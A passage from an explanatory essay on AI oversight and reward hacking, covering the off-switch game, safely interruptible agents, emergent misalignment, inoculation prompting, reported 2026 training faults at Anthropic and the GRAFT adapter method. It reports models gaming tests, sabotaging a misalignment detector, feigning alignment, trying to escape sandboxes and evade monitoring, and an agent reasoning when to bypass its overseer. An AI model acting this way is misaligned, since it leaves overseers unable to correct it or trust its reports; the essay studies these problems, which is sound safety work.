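The value of deferring falls below zero once m exceeds 0.75, and the agent would then do better to switch itself off than to ask. That error rate is extreme, but Wen and colleagues' raters came close to it in the reading task, approving about 70 percent of the wrong answers after RLHF. At m = 0.7, deferring would be worth only 0.04.

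A more confident agent has less reason to tolerate an overseer's mistakes. If it believes that the action is good with probability 0.9, acting alone appears to be worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the overseer is wrong about a fraction e of both good and bad actions, deferring appears to be worth 0.9 − 1.1e, which is less than 0.7 once e exceeds about 0.18. With e = 0.25, the agent would therefore bypass the overseer. But if the true probability was still 0.6, doing so would reduce its expected payoff from 0.25 to −0.2.

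The Road Runner agent did not have this kind of uncertainty. Like most reinforcement learning agents, it was trained on its score and penalties as the objective, not as evidence of what its designers wanted. From a block, it could learn only that one attempt had earned no reward. The off-switch game therefore supports building agents with this uncertainty, but it gives little reason to expect that ordinary training will produce an agent that accepts correction.

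### Interruptions that do not distort learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) aims only to ensure that being interrupted does not teach the agent to avoid or seek interruptions. This goal is more modest because it does not require the agent to value the person's judgement.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying is more important and earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person switches off the robot and brings it in. To use invented numbers, if carrying earns 10 points, sorting earns 6 and rain interrupts half of the trips before they earn anything, going outside earns 5 points on average. A robot that learns from these averages will stay inside, even though nobody intended to discourage it from carrying boxes.

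Some learning algorithms avoid this problem. Q-learning bases the value of going outside on the best action available once the robot is there, even if a person forced the robot to do something else. As long as the robot completes enough trips, Q-learning will continue to value going outside at 10. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action that actually followed, so it learns a value of 5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

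One of those conditions is that interruptions leave the agent enough chance to explore. If rain interrupted every trip, the robot could not learn the value of carrying. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, such as the one the Pong and Road Runner agents used, can have this property.

*Trial without Error* deliberately does the opposite, penalising the agent for every blocked action. This is reasonable if the overseer, unlike the person who brings the robot in because of the weather, wants the agent to learn which actions are dangerous. But the penalty also gives the agent another reason to prefer deaths that the Blocker misses. Removing the penalty would not have solved the problem in Road Runner, because a missed death still earned extra points. Safe interruptibility keeps the agent from learning to resist interruption, so it does not help when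 a dangerous action goes unblocked.

### Safety training after a model has learned to cheat

If nobody stops an exploit during training, developers can try to correct the model afterwards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). "Emergent misalignment" means that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to develop other kinds that nobody trained it to show.

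The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

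Anthropic then used RLHF as safety training. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned on programming tasks. One likely reason is that the safety training used prompts that resembled ordinary chats. For a developer, this may be worse than a correction that fails everywhere, because the model would pass a test made up of chat prompts.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked. The first was to prevent the model from hacking its rewards. The second was to vary the safety training so that it covered more than chats. The third, inoculation prompting, left the hacking in place but changed what the model learned from it.

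Later studies suggest that the wider misalignment does not always appear. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study without Anthropic's production environments and reproduced it only in part, as the title of their paper indicates: *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks with exploitable tests. Both models reliably learned to hack and also hacked in new environments with a different structure, but the researchers did not find egregious misalignment. The evidence that hacking spreads to new tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it spreads to lying and sabotage, which may depend on the model and on how its developers introduce the hacks.

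### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that might learn to write code that games its tests. They instruct the model to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" in the training prompts, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

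One proposed explanation is that a model told to cheat is following instructions, so training is less likely to make it dishonest in general, but a model that cheats despite a prohibition has to learn to disregard it. The Decoder reports results that fit this explanation, in which prompts that allowed hacking greatly reduced the wider misalignment and strict warnings increased it. The explanation may be incomplete. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, which ties the learned behaviour to that prompt regardless of its content.

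According to the same paper, Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that the method only partly protects against reward hacking itself in reinforcement learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it could replace the function that ran the tests with one that always passed. Without any countermeasure, it did so in 49.8 percent of responses under the prompt used in training. With inoculation prompting, the average rate was between 23 and 45 percent across four test conditions, and it varied widely between runs.

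These findings are consistent with the November study, in which inoculation was meant to stop hacking from turning into sabotage, and the model still learned to hack. A developer who wants working code also needs to remove the hacking.

Changing a model's beliefs about hacking before training seems less effective than changing the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being an aligned model. One was a fictional history of AI safety that began with the boat from CoastRunners. After training on the documents, the model trained on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so it could pass them only by cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. The experiment used only four training runs for this condition, but they cast doubt on the idea that a model only needs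 to read that cheating is acceptable to avoid this misalignment.

### Faults in Anthropic's own training

By 2026, Anthropic was dealing with these problems in models it intended to release. It described several of them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

In February, Anthropic noticed strange behaviour during the training of Mythos Preview. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), the model wrote comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that were not supposed to have one. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by piling up warnings and qualifications. Anthropic rolled the model back three days and changed the training environment before continuing.

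A rollback like this removes everything the model learned after the chosen version, including anything useful, so it works best when developers catch the problem early. With GPT-4o, going back far enough would have meant losing other improvements. Changing the environment was just as important, since the model would probably have learned the same habit again from the same reward.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It had been creating environments faster than its tools and staff could check them, and warnings that needed human attention were accumulating. More than 10 percent of the environments had a fault, such as a broken task, a wrong setting or an opportunity for reward hacking. Some reviewers had also sometimes dismissed a detector's correct warnings as false positives and approved faulty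 environments. Human oversight was therefore limited by reviewers' judgment as well as their time.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking, to learn what such environments could do to it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), Qi and colleagues published the study in August, and the model was nicknamed "Hacker Opus". In simulations, the model tried to escape from its sandbox (an isolated environment), attack other systems, change its own reward function and evade monitoring.

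The comparison was fairly strong. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparably dangerous behaviour. But the researchers chose the environments because they were hackable, so the experiment shows what concentrated exposure can do. Ordinary training with one faulty environment in ten may have a much smaller effect.

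Hacker Opus behaved about as well as the normal model in tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But if the researchers told it in a prompt that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. The misbehaviour was tied to the setting in which the model had learned it, much as RLHF in the earlier study had corrected behaviour in chats but not in programming. A safety test that never mentions a score could therefore miss the misbehaviour.

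### Stopping, blocking and testing

Real incidents led to broader interventions. In July and August, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, shortly after OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. A pause gives developers time to repair environments and monitors, but it does not undo earlier training updates.

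Anthropic also introduced a safeguard that resembles the Blocker. When a model under evaluation tries to leave its environment or unexpectedly connects to the internet, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is a useful addition because it prevents the agent from trying variations until one gets through. Anthropic admitted that it had been wrong to rely mainly on a single layer of protection.

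In a separate assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. This is sensible because an impossible task creates a pressure to cheat that ordinary chat prompts don't.

Correcting a model after training can at least be fast. In other work from 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and reached alignment scores close to those of Anthropic's released models. Even with high scores, the repair might not survive further reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues saw hacking return once they restored their flawed tests.

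Released models still differ greatly in how often they hack. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, on 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the evaluation 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The results do not show which training methods made the difference, but they suggest that capable models can be trained without high rates of hacking.

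### Removing the part that learned the hack

After every correction described so far, the developer still doesn't know how much of the hack remains in the policy. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to train the model so that the hack can be deleted. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters (small sets of extra parameters) to the model. Developers keep one after training and discard the other.

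During training, the model has two adapters, one of which developers will discard. A monitor checks each rollout for hacking. Flagged rollouts update only the adapter that will be discarded, while all others update both. The main advantage over penalizing flagged rollouts is that the model can go on earning rewards from hacks the monitor catches, so it has no incentive to find ones the monitor would miss.

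Hacks that the monitor misses also change the adapter that developers keep, but the method can still work if detected and undetected hacks are similar enough. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) explains that the discarded adapter may then make both kinds likely. When the model is already likely to produce an undetected hack, that hack causes only a small update, so the kept adapter learns little from it. The discarded adapter thus acts like an inoculation prompt.

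In the experiments, removing the adapter could prevent hacks, including ones the monitors could not detect, while the model kept what it had learned about the intended task. The models were small and the monitors simple, and the paper acknowledges that GRAFT can fail to remove hacking. If an undetected hack has little in common with the detected ones, the discarded adapter will not make it more likely, and the model developers keep will learn it in full. The waiting trick in the corner of Road Runner's screen might have been such a case, depending on whether the network treated it as another way of dying or as something new.

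Developers with several monitors can use some to penalise hacks and others to route updates. The paper recommends weighing the risk that a policy will learn to exploit a monitor against the possibility that a penalty may improve learning. Both uses require a monitor that catches at least some hacks, so developers still need people who can recognise hacks.
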